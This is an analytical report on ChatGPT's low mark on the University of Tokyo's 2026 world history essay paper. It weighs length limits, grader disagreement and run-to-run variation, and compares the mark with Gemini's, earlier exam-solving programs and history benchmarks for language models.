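| Ignore text past 600 characters, if the points are spread evenly | 11 |
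| Ignore text past 600 characters, if the last 150 only repeat earlier points | 14 |
| Ignore text past 600 characters, if the last 150 contain all the connections | 8 |
| Deduct 3 points for any overrun | 11 |
| Deduct 1 point for each of the 5 extra lines | 9 |
| Give no marks | 0 |

The graders probably read the answers to the end, since The Asia Business Daily reports that they deducted points for length. If they had stopped at 600 characters, the mark of 8 would look like a failure of logic. Writers often save their explanation for the end, so the graders would have found the facts and none of the connections, which would fit the comment about knowledge with weak connections.

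The next table applies the same rules to the whole paper. It divides the points as before, with 20 for the long essay, 30 for five shorter ones and 10 for the short answers. It assumes that ChatGPT gets all the short answers right, and that every essay earns 70% before any penalty, like the one above, and runs over the limit by a quarter.

| Rule | Whole paper (of 60) |
|---|---|
| No penalty for length | 45 (75%) |
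| Ignore the excess, with points spread evenly | 38 (63%) |
| Deduct 3 points from the long essay and 1 from each shorter one | 37 (62%) |
| Give no marks for any essay | 10 (17%) |

The two milder rules would take off 7 or 8 points, about a sixth of what ChatGPT lost. That estimate is probably too high, since the newspaper mentions only "instances" of deductions and not a penalty on every essay.

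If the graders ignored everything past the limit, the answers would have had to be seven times the allowed length to bring the mark down to 15, or 4,200 characters for a 600-character question. If the graders instead rejected whole essays, they would have had to reject essays worth about 43 of the 50 essay points. If the 25% covers only the essays, the answers would still have had to be 2.8 times the allowed length, or the rejected essays would have had to be worth about 32 of the 50 points.

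A line limit can also lower a mark without any penalty for length. If a model keeps all its facts and makes room by cutting the clauses that connect them, its answer will fit the space but still earn a low mark, and the graders would criticize its logic rather than its length.

### Gemini's 80% on the same pages

Gemini also worked from the exam pages and lost only 12 of the 60 points, for all reasons combined, so the scanned pages alone can't explain ChatGPT's mark. If ChatGPT lost no more points for length than Gemini could have, at least 33 of its 45 lost points must have another cause.

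The two models may have interpreted an unclear limit differently, however. For example, Gemini might have assumed 30 characters to a line and ChatGPT 40. This would matter little if the graders deducted only a few points for overlong answers, but if they rejected those answers, it could account for most of the gap between the models even if their essays were equally good. Still, if the graders had rejected most of ChatGPT's essays, they would probably have given that as the main reason for its low mark.

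LifePrompt could largely settle the question by publishing the number of characters in each answer. It could also give ChatGPT the same questions with the limits stated in characters, and ask the same instructors to mark the new answers.

### Is keeping to length part of writing history?

A writer with 600 characters for a century of history has to leave out nearly everything and judge what mattered most. Niigata University's model answers for its 2025 world history exam show this on a small scale. For one question, evidently about the Council of Constance, a church council of the early 15th century, the university published two answers, of 99 and 91 characters. Both cover the council's recognition of the pope in Rome, the burning of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, the resistance of his followers and the continued decline of papal power. The longer one also explains that Hus regarded the Bible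 as the highest authority, while the shorter one instead mentions that the council ended the split in the papacy. A 100-character limit would leave little room for both points.

Some examiners treat this kind of selection as a skill in its own right. Kagoshima University set a 100-character question about a text on AI, and said it wanted to see whether candidates could select from the information given and express it properly within the limit. That wasn't a history question, but history answers with a line limit require the same skill.

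A line limit also keeps the marking fair. When graders give points for each correct item, a candidate with unlimited space could gain points by listing everything that might be relevant. ChatGPT would benefit most, because it can produce far more facts than any applicant.

The opposing view is that the length limit is a formality, and that a good explanation in 750 characters shows the same understanding of history as one in 600. Zhang and colleagues penalized overlong text less than short text in their scoring because a reader can delete the excess. Historians routinely send editors drafts that are too long, and a ChatGPT user can get a shorter version within seconds.

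Whether the lost points reflect ChatGPT's grasp of history depends on why it wrote too much. If it thought it had 800 characters and chose its material well for that length, it misunderstood the answer sheet rather than the history. If it knew the limit but couldn't decide what to leave out, the graders were right to count this against it as a historian. An instructor could check by cutting the answer to 600 characters. If this didn't require removing anything that earned points, the extra text was padding, and ChatGPT had at least found the right material.

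## Would another model, another attempt or another grader have produced a different mark?

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, earned 80% on the paper where ChatGPT earned 25%. Another grader might have given ChatGPT quite a few more points, but probably not enough to match Gemini. The result of a second attempt is harder to predict, because the press accounts give only one world history mark for ChatGPT, and one bad decision at the start could have spoiled every essay that followed.

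### What Gemini's mark rules out

Gemini scored 48 points, 33 more than ChatGPT's 15. If both models got ten one-point short answers right, Gemini earned 38 of the 50 essay points and ChatGPT earned 5. If the percentages cover only the essays, Gemini earned 40 essay points and ChatGPT earned 12.5.

The illustrative marking scheme allots 20 of the essay's 50 points to facts and 30 to logical connections. To reach 38, Gemini would have needed at least 18 of the 30 points for connections. So a language model available in early 2026 could apparently write the kind of historical explanation that Kawaijuku's instructors wanted, in Japanese and in very little space.

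That rules out any explanation of ChatGPT's mark that would apply equally to both models. The instructors can't have refused on principle to give an AI's essays a high mark, and their marking scheme can't have been too strict for any AI to satisfy. The lack of internet access can't have been decisive either.

Gemini's mark doesn't show whether ChatGPT is consistently weak in world history or did unusually badly on this attempt. Gemini may also have done unusually well. If different instructors marked the two models' answers, some of the gap could be because one graded more strictly than the other.

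Some evidence points to a lasting weakness. The Asia Business Daily reports that ChatGPT struggled with Japanese and with more than one history subject, yet it earned full marks in five of the 11 subjects in LifePrompt's test. Bad luck alone would be unlikely to concentrate the low marks in the humanities. However, the Japanese history paper also sets its length limits in lines, so if ChatGPT misunderstood how long a line was, the same mistake could have lowered its marks in both history papers.

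### The Toshin test

The prep school Toshin gave the University of Tokyo's papers to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 25 and 26 February, as soon as each day's exam ended, so that the models couldn't find answers online. It left out the Chinese model DeepSeek, which had scored poorly in a 2025 trial and whose latest version was from December 2025.

Nagase, Toshin's parent company, doesn't specify whether it used the Thinking version of GPT-5.2. The time the models took on mathematics suggests it used a reasoning model, but that could also have been Pro.

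Toshin's staff wrote model answers and a marking scheme on the day of the exam, and gave partial credit. All three models scored at least 80% in both the humanities and the sciences. Claude did best, with nearly 90%, followed by Gemini and then GPT in both tracks. By comparison, the lowest-scoring successful applicants usually get about 60% of the points for the Common Test and second-stage exam combined.

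In LifePrompt's test, ChatGPT beat Gemini in the sciences by 7 points out of 550. It came last in the sciences in Toshin's test, which used a newer Gemini, typed questions, fresh answers and different graders. Any of these differences could easily erase a 7-point lead, but a lead of 33 points out of 60 is much harder to explain that way.

All three models got full marks in humanities mathematics, but Nagase found that elsewhere they had trouble with diagrams, and that Claude couldn't draw a region on a plane for a mathematics question, though it did the calculations leading up to the drawing.

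The other weakness was in Japanese history, where candidates read historical sources and write about the period. The models tended only to summarise the sources. Nagase suspected that the concrete details in the sources had influenced the models, whereas the examiners wanted candidates to restate the content using the terms of Japanese history.

For example, a source might describe villagers who swear an oath together and refuse to deliver rice to the manager of an estate. A summary would repeat these facts accurately but not explain their historical significance. A better answer would identify this as a self-governing village of the late medieval period and explain that such villages weakened landowners' hold on their estates.

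Kawaijuku's instructors similarly complained that ChatGPT had knowledge but connected it weakly. In both cases, the answers contained correct material but didn't use it to answer the question. But Nagase attributes this habit to generative AI in general and is discussing a different paper, so it can't explain why ChatGPT did so much worse than Gemini in world history.

### Could GPT-5.2 have scored 25% in Toshin's test too?

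The text of Nagase's release gives no marks for world history, so GPT's mark can only be estimated from its total. The second-stage exam is out of 440 points, and 80% of that is 352. The table shows what GPT would have needed on the other papers to reach 352, assuming that the humanities total counted world history and Japanese history, the two papers in this group that Nagase mentions.

| World history mark (of 60) | Needed on all other papers (of 380) | Needed on Japanese, English and Japanese history (of 300), after full marks in mathematics |
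|---|---|---|
| 15 (25%) | 337 (89%) | 257 (86%) |
| 30 (50%) | 322 (85%) | 242 (81%) |
| 48 (80%) | 304 (80%) | 224 (75%) |

A mark of 15 is therefore possible, but it would have required an average of 86% on the three papers in the last column, including the one in which the models tended to write summaries.

LifePrompt's results give a rough idea of what GPT might have scored on those papers. It got about 90% in English, which is 108 points. In Japanese, it got at most about 76% in the science track, if the assumptions behind that estimate are right, and the same percentage here would be 91 points. For Japanese history, Gemini's 70% is a fairly generous guess for GPT and gives 42 points. With 80 for mathematics, the total is 321, so GPT would have needed at least 31 points in world history to reach 352, which is 52%, or twice what Kawaijuku's instructors gave it.

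This estimate depends on marks from another prep school, and a few more points for Japanese would lower it considerably. If GPT had earned 90% in Japanese, 14 points in world history would have been enough.

In LifePrompt's test, ChatGPT earned 452 points in the humanities. About 107 of them came from the Common Test, which leaves 345 of 440 for the second-stage exam, or 78%. GPT scored at least 7 points higher in Toshin's test. In the sciences, the score was higher in LifePrompt's test. Subtracting 107 from ChatGPT's 503 points leaves 396, or 90%, while Toshin's best model came close to 90% and GPT scored below that model.

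GPT scored slightly lower with Toshin's staff in the sciences and slightly higher in the humanities, so they weren't simply more generous. A higher history mark would explain the gain in the humanities, but those 7 points could also have come from Japanese, and the totals don't show how much either mark changed.

Nagase would also have had a reason to mention a very low world history mark. The subtitle of its release refers to a "wall" of diagrams and historical sources that the models had yet to get past, and 25% on a history paper would have been a more striking example than either. The omission is weak evidence that there was no such mark, since the release is short and mainly promotes Toshin's courses.

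GPT-5.2 probably earned more than 25% in world history from Toshin, though the evidence is circumstantial. Even a published mark of 60% or 70% wouldn't show why the mark was higher, because Toshin used a different attempt, different graders, a different question format and a different way of stating the length limits.

### The missing mark from Kyoto

LifePrompt's test on the Kyoto University exams could offer a better comparison, because it used the same model and Kawaijuku's teachers marked those answers too. But neither Kyodo News nor the other press accounts give a mark for Kyoto's world history paper.

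The totals don't help much. According to Kyoto University's *Guide Book 2027*, the exam for the Faculty of Law is worth 885 points, so ChatGPT's score of 771 was 114 short of full marks. The guide doesn't divide the points by subject. Law applicants take only one history or geography subject, and LifePrompt may have counted one other than world history.

If it did count world history, the total could hide very low essay marks. Kyoto's paper normally has many short answers and two essays of up to 300 characters, which are worth about 40% of the points. A model that got every short answer right but earned only 10% of the essay points would still score 64% on the paper. If the paper carries 100 points for law, the model would lose 36 points on it, out of the 114 lost in total.

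At Kyoto University, ChatGPT earned 87% of the points for law and 92% for medicine. At the University of Tokyo, it earned 82% in the humanities and 91% in the sciences. The smaller gap at Kyoto would fit with ChatGPT losing fewer points on the history paper there, but the two universities also weight their subjects differently.

ChatGPT's mark on the Kyoto essays would be especially useful because their length limits are in characters, not lines. If ChatGPT did well on them, its low mark on the Tokyo exam would look more like a problem with line limits or longer essays. If both Kyoto essays were also weak, a lasting weakness in historical explanation would be more likely. LifePrompt or Kawaijuku could publish the mark without rerunning the test.

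### How much could another grader have changed?

Graders often disagree about history essays. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has estimated how often candidates receive the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them. Its 2018 figures were about 96% for a mathematics qualification and a little over half for history. However, nearly all candidates received that grade or an adjacent one.

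A grade in these exams typically covers about a tenth of the available marks, which would be 6 points on the University of Tokyo's paper. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini would span more than five grades.

The comparison makes graders look somewhat too consistent, because English qualifications combine several papers, so some errors cancel out. English examiners also train on a common marking scheme. Instructors at one prep school probably do something similar, but two prep schools with separate schemes could disagree more.

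To see how much more, take the earlier case in which the connections were vague, half the facts didn't fit the question, and the long essay was over the limit. The strict grader below gives the same marks as before. The lenient one gives every vague connection half its points and takes 3 points off the long essay.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Long essay (of 20) | 0 | 7 |
| Shorter essays (of 30) | 6 | 15 |
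| Short answers (of 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Whole paper (of 60) | 16 | 32 |

The lenient grader gives the same answers 32 points, twice as many. Neither mark is unreasonable, since "against this background" tells the reader a little. But 32 is still 16 points below Gemini's mark, and the lenient grader would probably have given Gemini more than 48.

If the same Kawaijuku instructors marked both models, their strictness can't explain the whole gap, because it applied to Gemini as well. It could have widened the gap, since strict marking of connections takes more marks from a vague writer than from a precise one. If each model had its own grader, about half the gap could in principle come from the graders, but the rest would have to come from the essays.

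### How much could another attempt have changed?

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can write a different essay each time it answers the same question. A different opening sentence may lead to a different selection of facts, and 600 characters leave little room to recover from a poor start.

Higashida's *User-Grounded Fidelity Probes* found that a single attempt can be misleading even when a computer does the marking. Higashida gave models nested programming tasks and ran their code to score how far they got. Three Claude models of the same generation seemed to differ in ability by tier after one attempt each, but the difference disappeared after five. The models did differ in reliability. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the hardest level of nesting in all five attempts, while the other models' results varied widely.

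Those programming tasks show that one attempt per model can produce a ranking that more attempts would overturn, but they don't show how much GPT-5.2's history essays vary.

For ordinary variation, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that luck in writing and marking together gives each essay's mark a standard deviation of 25% of its points. That would be 5 points for a 20-point essay and 1.5 points for each of five 6-point essays. If the luck is independent from one essay to the next, the standard deviation for the whole set is

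√(5² + 5 × 1.5²) ≈ 6 points.

The standard deviation of the difference between two models' marks is √2 times that of a single model's mark, or about 8.5 points. The 33-point gap is almost four times that. Even with a generous 25% allowance for luck, two equally good models would produce a gap this large in the same direction less than once in 10,000 tests.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes the errors in each essay were independent. ChatGPT may have answered the whole paper at once, and decided near the start how long a line was, how much detail to include or how carefully to revise. A bad decision of this kind would affect every essay, and the errors would add up instead of cancelling out. Separate bad luck on each essay is therefore very unlikely, but the calculation is little help in estimating the chance of one bad run.

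A test of this size could easily include a bad run even if bad runs are rare. If LifePrompt's three models each answered papers in 11 subjects, they produced 33 marks. If only one run in 50 went badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad run among the 33 would be about 49%. Newspapers would naturally pick out that result.

For the same reason, a second attempt by ChatGPT would be more likely to score above 15 than below it. The lowest of many marks is usually due partly to bad luck, and an essay mark close to zero cannot fall much further. But ChatGPT's difficulties with Japanese and Japanese history suggest that its usual world history mark was also below Gemini's, though perhaps not by 33 points.

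A small experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. LifePrompt could have ChatGPT and Gemini each answer the paper five times, which would take only minutes. Two instructors could then each mark all ten sets without knowing which model had written them. If ChatGPT's five marks were all near 15, the weakness would be real. If four were near 48 and one was near 15, the published mark probably came from a bad run. If the two instructors gave the same essays very different marks, the mark would depend a good deal on who graded it.

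## How did earlier systems do on the same kind of essay?

In 2016 a computer program scored 16 out of 60 on a mock version of the world history paper by joining sentences copied from textbooks. If ChatGPT's 25% was for the whole paper, it scored 15, one point less, ten years later. The questions and graders were different, so the two marks don't show which system was better. Unlike LifePrompt's test, the older tests include the average marks of students who answered the same questions.

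### The Todai Robot project

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) began the project in 2011, hoping a computer could pass the University of Tokyo ("Todai") exam by 2021. From 2013 the project's programs took prep schools' mock exams every year. Universities and companies wrote separate programs for each subject, and the project counted the best result in each. According to NII's *センター試験模試6科目で偏差値50以上* (2016), the exams were meant to measure progress objectively, to help people judge where AI might replace humans.

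The project worked with QA Lab, a series of evaluations in which teams from several countries tested their software on Japanese world history exams. QA Lab was part of NTCIR, a Japanese programme for evaluating search and question-answering systems, and reported results in 2014, 2016 and 2017.

The project needed separate programs for the multiple-choice questions and the essays in world history. In 2016 its multiple-choice program scored 77 out of 100 on a mock of the national test that preceded the Common Test, while students averaged 45.

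### How a program wrote a history essay

Sakamoto, Takada and Ishioroshi (2017), in *世界史：東大型論述問題と語句記述問題への挑戦*, describe the program they built for the written paper. Its sources were three school textbooks and a glossary. For the long essay, it worked as follows:

1. Read the question for the terms that the answer must include, the period it covers and the character limit.
2. For each term, find sentences in the sources that contain it and fall within the period.
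3. Score each sentence by how far the content of the question implies it.
4. Combine sentences so that every term appears, and put them in order of date.
5. Discard combinations that are too long, and output the one with the highest total score.

If *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the chosen sentences, *v* is a sentence's score and *L* is the character limit, the last step amounts to

maximise *v*(*s*₁) + … + *v*(*sₙ*), subject to length(*s*₁) + … + length(*sₙ*) ≤ *L*.

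This total does not depend on how the sentences relate to each other. So the program would always replace a sentence with a higher-scoring one that fits, even if the original explained the sentence after it.

For the shorter essays, the program identified the subject of the question and the kind of information required. For a question about the political activities of the first US president, it would identify George Washington, then choose a glossary sentence that the researchers had labelled as describing a person's activities. It then shortened the sentence to fit the length limit.

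Sakamoto, Ishioroshi and colleagues describe one way to do the cutting in *Forst*. Their software split a sentence into statements, each made up of a verb and the phrases attached to it, and deleted some of them. For example, deleting the first statement from "Egypt was short of money, so it sold its Suez Canal shares to Britain, which occupied the country in 1882" saves space but removes the reason for the sale. But the method helped the software answer more questions. On one set of 21 short essays from real entrance exams, it left three blank instead of seven.

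Sakamoto, Takada and Ishioroshi also print a sample long essay. The question was about politics and religion along the oasis trade route between western Europe and China, from the 4th to the early 7th century. It allowed 18 lines and required eight terms. The answer uses all eight but never mentions the trade route. It begins with Europe in the time of Charlemagne, about two centuries too late, and states twice that Constantine legalised Christianity in 313. Two sentences describe the rise and fall of Sasanian Persia without naming it, presumably because the textbook had just done so. Yang Jian, who reunified China, is identified only as a nobleman from the same state as someone else.

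### What the graders gave these essays

Prep school lecturers marked the project's answers on the same scale as the students'. NII reports these results, with student averages in brackets:

| | 2015 mock exam, Sundai | 2016 mock exam, Yoyogi Seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Long essay | 9 of 26 (4.3) | 3 of 20 (4.6) |
| Shorter essays | 4 of 24 (6.5) | 4 of 20 (3.5) |
| Names and terms | 8 of 10 (6.4) | 9 of 20 (6.4) |
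| Whole paper | 21 of 60 (17.2) | 16 of 60 (14.5) |

The drop from 21 to 16 is misleading because people helped the software in 2015. *Overview of the NTCIR-12 QA Lab-2 Task*, by Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues, lists ten attempts at that year's mock exam, and the only one that scored 21 involved manual intervention. The best fully automatic attempt scored 16. One attempt scored 30, but people intervened at many points, including to generate sentences.

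ChatGPT's 15 out of 60 would have been close to the average on either mock exam for students preparing for the University of Tokyo. The Sundai exam was held in August, half a year before the real one, so the students who eventually got in had probably improved by the time they sat the real exam. Still, ChatGPT's mark looks more like that of an applicant who isn't ready yet than a complete failure. Gemini's 48 would have been about three times the average. That could also mean the 2026 paper was easier or Kawaijuku's instructors marked more generously, in which case ChatGPT's 15 was worse than it looks.

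Mock exams vary a lot in difficulty. Sakamoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2017), in *FelisCatusZero*, give expert marks for four long essays by the same line of software, which the team adjusted slightly each time:

| Mock exam | Program | Student average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 28 (14%) | 7.3 (26%) |
| Second | 9 of 26 (35%) | 4.3 (17%) |
| Third | 3 of 20 (15%) | 4.6 (23%) |
| Fourth | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9.2 (46%) |

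The second and third marks are for the long essays of 2015 and 2016, so the 9 probably reflects some human help. A formatting error lowered the first mark by hiding the question's time range from the program.

The fourth essay is the most informative because it earned half the points even though the program could not connect one sentence to the next. The grader must have given credit for isolated facts, or for explanations contained in a single textbook sentence. If Kawaijuku's instructors marked the same way, weak connections alone should not have brought an essay with plenty of relevant knowledge close to zero.

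If ChatGPT's essays earned only about 10%, they scored lower than the program did on any of these four. If the 25% was for the essays alone, they scored in the middle of the program's range.

### Could a computer mark the essays?

Expert marking was expensive, so QA Lab also tried automatic measures. ROUGE counts how many words, or sequences of words, an essay shares with a model answer. The pyramid method divides model answers into points, which three assessors weight from 0 to 3. An essay's score is the total weight of the points it covers.

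In the evaluation reported in 2016, a human expert marked each team's main answers to the long essay questions. The correlation with these marks was 0.82 for the pyramid method and between 0.62 and 0.65 for two versions of ROUGE (1 would be a perfect match). But attempts with the same ROUGE score could get very different marks. On the 2015 mock exam, an attempt by Nagoya University and the hand-assisted attempt that scored 30 both averaged 0.41 on ROUGE for single words. Both also got eight of the ten names right, but the Nagoya attempt scored only 10 points in total, so its essays earned about 2 points, compared with 22 for the other attempt's. This may be partly because the ROUGE average counted all six essays equally, while the long one was worth more than half of the essay points.

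The 2017 evaluation used real University of Tokyo essay questions from 2000 to 2014. In *Overview of the NTCIR-13 QA Lab-3 Task*, Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues compared the automatic measures' rankings of the essays with those of human experts. For the Japanese essays, the pyramid method's rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.43 in the second, and the correlation for ROUGE on word pairs fell from 0.60 to 0.12.

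These measures are poor at detecting the fault that Kawaijuku's instructors described in 2026. Replacing "and" with "because" can turn two facts into an explanation, but it changes the overlap by only one word.

### What the older essays lacked

Human judges in the 2017 evaluation rated each essay's grammar, repetition, clarity of reference, fluency, and coherence and structure. They generally gave low ratings for clarity of reference and coherence. An essay has poor clarity of reference if the reader can't tell who or what a sentence is about, as with the unnamed empire in the sample answer.

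The programs also missed many of the facts. In a separate task, teams only had to find relevant passages, and could submit up to three times the essay's length. Even so, the best Japanese entries found 29% of the model answers' points in the first round and 20% in the second.

*FelisCatusZero* includes an example in which the program gave relevant facts that did little to answer the question. The University of Tokyo had asked how new transport and communications encouraged the colonisation of Asia and Africa and strengthened local nationalism, and the Baghdad Railway was one of the required terms. The program wrote that Germany won the right to build the railway in 1899 and that only part of it opened. The model answer connected the railway to the question by explaining that Germany planned it as part of its advance into the Middle East.

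The program did better with the Suez Canal. It found and copied a textbook sentence explaining that the canal's opening had encouraged the great powers to advance into Africa. It could not make such a connection itself by combining two sentences from different pages.

The builders, Sakamoto and colleagues, concluded that the essays' structure needed correcting as well as the choice of sentences. Sakamoto, Takada and Ishioroshi wanted future versions to do more than line up extracts, because extraction alone often couldn't produce an answer that fit the question's purpose.

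### GPT-4 in 2024 and o1 in 2025

Language models made this kind of assembly unnecessary because they write their own sentences. LifePrompt first gave one the University of Tokyo's own exam in March 2024 and repeated the test in March 2025, according to Endo's slides. OpenAI's GPT-4 failed in 2024, and o1, an early reasoning model, became the first to pass in 2025.

IntelliNews reports that ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the Common Test subjects that applicants to one of the humanities tracks usually take. Kawaijuku estimated that an applicant needed 89% in 2026 for an even chance of admission to that track.

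The press accounts give no comparable series of marks for the history essays. Kyodo News describes all three rounds of the University of Tokyo test but gives a history mark only for 2026. ChatGPT's 15 points could therefore be higher or lower than o1's mark. The graders said in general terms that written arguments had improved since 2025, which makes a higher mark somewhat more likely. The only specific criticism of theirs from 2025 that the press reported was about mathematics, where o1 lost marks for faulty and thin explanations.

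### Mathematics improved faster both times

The Todai Robot project made a similar gain in science mathematics ten years before ChatGPT rose from 38 points to full marks. Its mark on mock versions of that paper rose from 20 in 2015, assuming full credit for working, to 80 in 2016, while its best fully automatic mark in world history was 16 in both years.

| | World history (of 60) | Science mathematics (of 120) |
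|---|---|---|
| Todai Robot, 2015 | 16 automatic, 21 with human help | 20 |
| Todai Robot, 2016 | 16 | 80 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | not reported | not reported |
| o1, 2025 | not reported | 38 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, 2026 | 15, if the 25% covers the whole paper | 120 |

The table also shows why marks from different exams are hard to compare. The 2016 program scored more than twice as much in mathematics as o1 did in 2025, but it was a specialised system, and it took a mock exam graded by a different prep school.

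In the 2016 mathematics program, one part translated the question into formal notation and another solved it with computer algebra. Once the translation was right, the second part could work out each step from the one before. The history program could find a sentence about a falling copper price and another about government debt, but it had no method for working out whether one had caused the other.

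Reasoning models don't have separate parts of this kind, but they are still easier to train in mathematics than in history. A computer can check many mathematical answers, so developers can reward a model for correct answers to a huge number of problems. A history essay needs a judge, and the QA Lab results show how unreliable a simple automatic judge can be.

### Is it the same fault?

The complaints from 2017 and 2026 were similar: the essays contained relevant facts but didn't connect them well. The causes must be different, though, because the older program chose its sentences from a fixed stock and couldn't write new ones to connect them. A language model can use its previous sentences as it writes each new one, so it can add a reason, or choose the next fact because it follows from the last, as Gemini apparently did.

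ChatGPT could still have written an essay structured like the older program's, with better grammar and smoother transitions. When a question supplies a list of terms, one easy way to answer is to write a sentence about each in date order. This would be a tendency rather than a technical limit, and a different instruction or more training might change it. The thin explanations in mathematics also disappeared within a year.

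It's also possible that ChatGPT couldn't explain how the events were connected. A follow-up question could help tell these explanations apart. If an essay mentioned a fall in export prices and then a rise in debt, an instructor could ask the model how the first had led to the second. A good answer would show that ChatGPT could explain the connection but had left it out of the essay, while a vague or false one would suggest a gap in its understanding of the history.

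## What do other tests show about how models reason about history?

On a large test of Chinese history, GPT-5.2 Thinking again scored only about half as high as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which makes it less likely that its 25% on the Tokyo exam was one unlucky attempt. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, earned nearly full marks for its essays on the Polish school-leaving exam, but the marking scheme gave almost no weight to whether an essay argued for the right conclusion.

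### The same two models on Chinese history

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the history of China's imperial examination, which selected officials for about 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria. In 360 of these questions, the models had to explain a term, set out facts, or reason about a historical issue. Each criterion was worth 1 to 5 points, and models lost points for faults such as inventing a source. The final score was a percentage of the points available.

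GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 14.1% on these questions. Gemini scored 26.7%, both with and without its thinking mode. The table shows how many criteria of each kind the models met.

| Kind of criterion | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Defining concepts | 32% | 51% |
| Setting out facts | 13% | 24% |
| Comparing periods or places | 10% | 26% |
| Reasoning from evidence | 21% | 25% |
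| Judging overall significance | 26% | 44% |
| Combining scholars' views | 8% | 12% |

The ranking is the same as on the Tokyo exam, but ChatGPT's apparent weakness is different. Kawaijuku's instructors thought it had the knowledge but connected it badly. Here it scored close to Gemini on reasoning from evidence and well behind on facts. However, the facts were far more specialised than those in a school exam, and ChatGPT may simply have written shorter answers, which would cover fewer of the criteria.

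An AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers. On a sample of 50 answers, its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks, so it was a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

The scores also depended on the instructions. When Gao and colleagues told the models to answer as a senior historian, ChatGPT's score rose to 19.4% and Gemini's to 32.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled from 13% to 26% when they told it to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved. LifePrompt's instructions could therefore have affected the Tokyo marks considerably. But ChatGPT trailed Gemini by 9 to 13 percentage points under all five sets of instructions the researchers tried.

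Low scores were normal on this test. About 20 history professors and doctoral students averaged 29% without reference books and 61% with them, while the best models averaged about 34%.

The other 40 questions required an essay in the style of a candidate of the time, usually with a fixed structure and a list of forbidden words. GPT-5.2 Thinking met all the structure criteria and 87% of those for period style and rules. It could evidently follow elaborate essay rules when the question stated them.

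### Recalling facts

Models do very well on school history questions but much worse on specialist ones. In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024), Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models using a database of 36,000 facts about some 600 past societies. The models had to choose whether a feature, such as a type of weapon or institution, was present or absent in a society, and whether the evidence was direct or indirect. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high school world history.

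These models are long out of date, but the difference between school and specialist knowledge still appeared in the Chinese test. That difference matters less for the University of Tokyo's exam, which is based on the school curriculum.

Models' performance also varies with the country a question is about. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams of 2023 to 2025. Nearly all did worse on the short questions about Poland than on those about the rest of the world, by up to 10.8 percentage points. A similar gap could have contributed to ChatGPT's weak mark in Japanese history, but it wouldn't explain its low mark in world history.

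### Explaining causes

History was by far the hardest subject in a test of causal reasoning described in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*. The test used scenarios from five subject areas. At least four of the six models failed on 42 of the scenarios, and 33 of these were about history, although history made up only a fifth of the test. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) suggests three reasons:

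- Nobody can rerun an event to see what would have happened without a supposed cause.
- Historical writing often favours a clear story with one main cause.
- Models learn from a great deal of text that states such single causes as established fact.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this problem in an answer about American slavery, writing that a surge up to 1860 was "driven purely through this system of escalating violence and physical coercion". The claim comes largely from the historian Edward Baptist, who argued that torture made enslaved people pick more cotton. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode credit better varieties of cotton for much of the increase.

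Active History's *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* (2026) compares six models' answers to this question. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, began by questioning the premise. It named Baptist's book, wrote that "the argument is still contested", and then explained the objections.

Gemini stated a clear and specific causal link here but left out a competing cause, which is a different fault from the one Kawaijuku's instructors described. Even a strict grader might give such an answer full credit in a 600-character essay, which has little room to cover a debate between historians.

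### Comparing periods and regions

Of the four abilities, comparison has the least evidence, because only 173 of the 10,891 criteria in the Chinese test were about it. The best result for comparison was only 34%, by Gemini without its thinking mode.

Some models lost marks because they treated institutions from different dynasties as the same. For example, some equated the metropolitan exam of the Ming and Qing dynasties with its counterpart under the Tang and Song, which had a different name. A good comparison would have explained what changed.

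Trzoss and colleagues saw a related fault in Poland, where the models named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order, particularly in questions about the country's communist era. This kind of error would seriously weaken a University of Tokyo essay about change over a century, because an explanation fails if its cause comes after its effect.

Few questions in any of these tests compare regions. The tests measure how much models know about different parts of the world, not how well they can explain why, for example, two colonies developed differently.

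### Reading sources

Historians read a source both for its content and as the work of a particular person at a particular time, and models are better at the first kind of reading than the second.

In one Polish question, candidates had to decide which of two passages from a chronicle described later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong in all three attempts because they compared what the passages said and paid too little attention to the author's situation. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right. But when asked to find the oldest of three documents, GPT-5.4 earned a point in only one of three attempts, while the Gemini models earned full marks every time. The mistake on the chronicle question resembles Toshin's complaint that models merely summarised the sources in the Japanese history paper.

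Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, built a much harder test called HistBench. Its 414 questions involve manuscripts, inscriptions, images and recordings, and draw on 29 languages. GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly with internet access, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.5%. A system that gave GPT-4o tools for handwriting, translation and academic searches reached 27.5%.

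These scores understate the models' ability, because Qiu and colleagues removed questions that more than two existing models could solve. Every question is either multiple-choice or answered with a single name, date or phrase, so a model could do well on HistBench and still write a poor essay.

Models also make mistakes about history in everyday use. The historian Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It named the publisher as the author. It then pointed her to a real entry about the book in Goebbels' diary, but in a later session denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned it. In a third session it recommended a neo-Nazi edition as a "scholarly resource". Waddington noticed these problems because she already knew the material.

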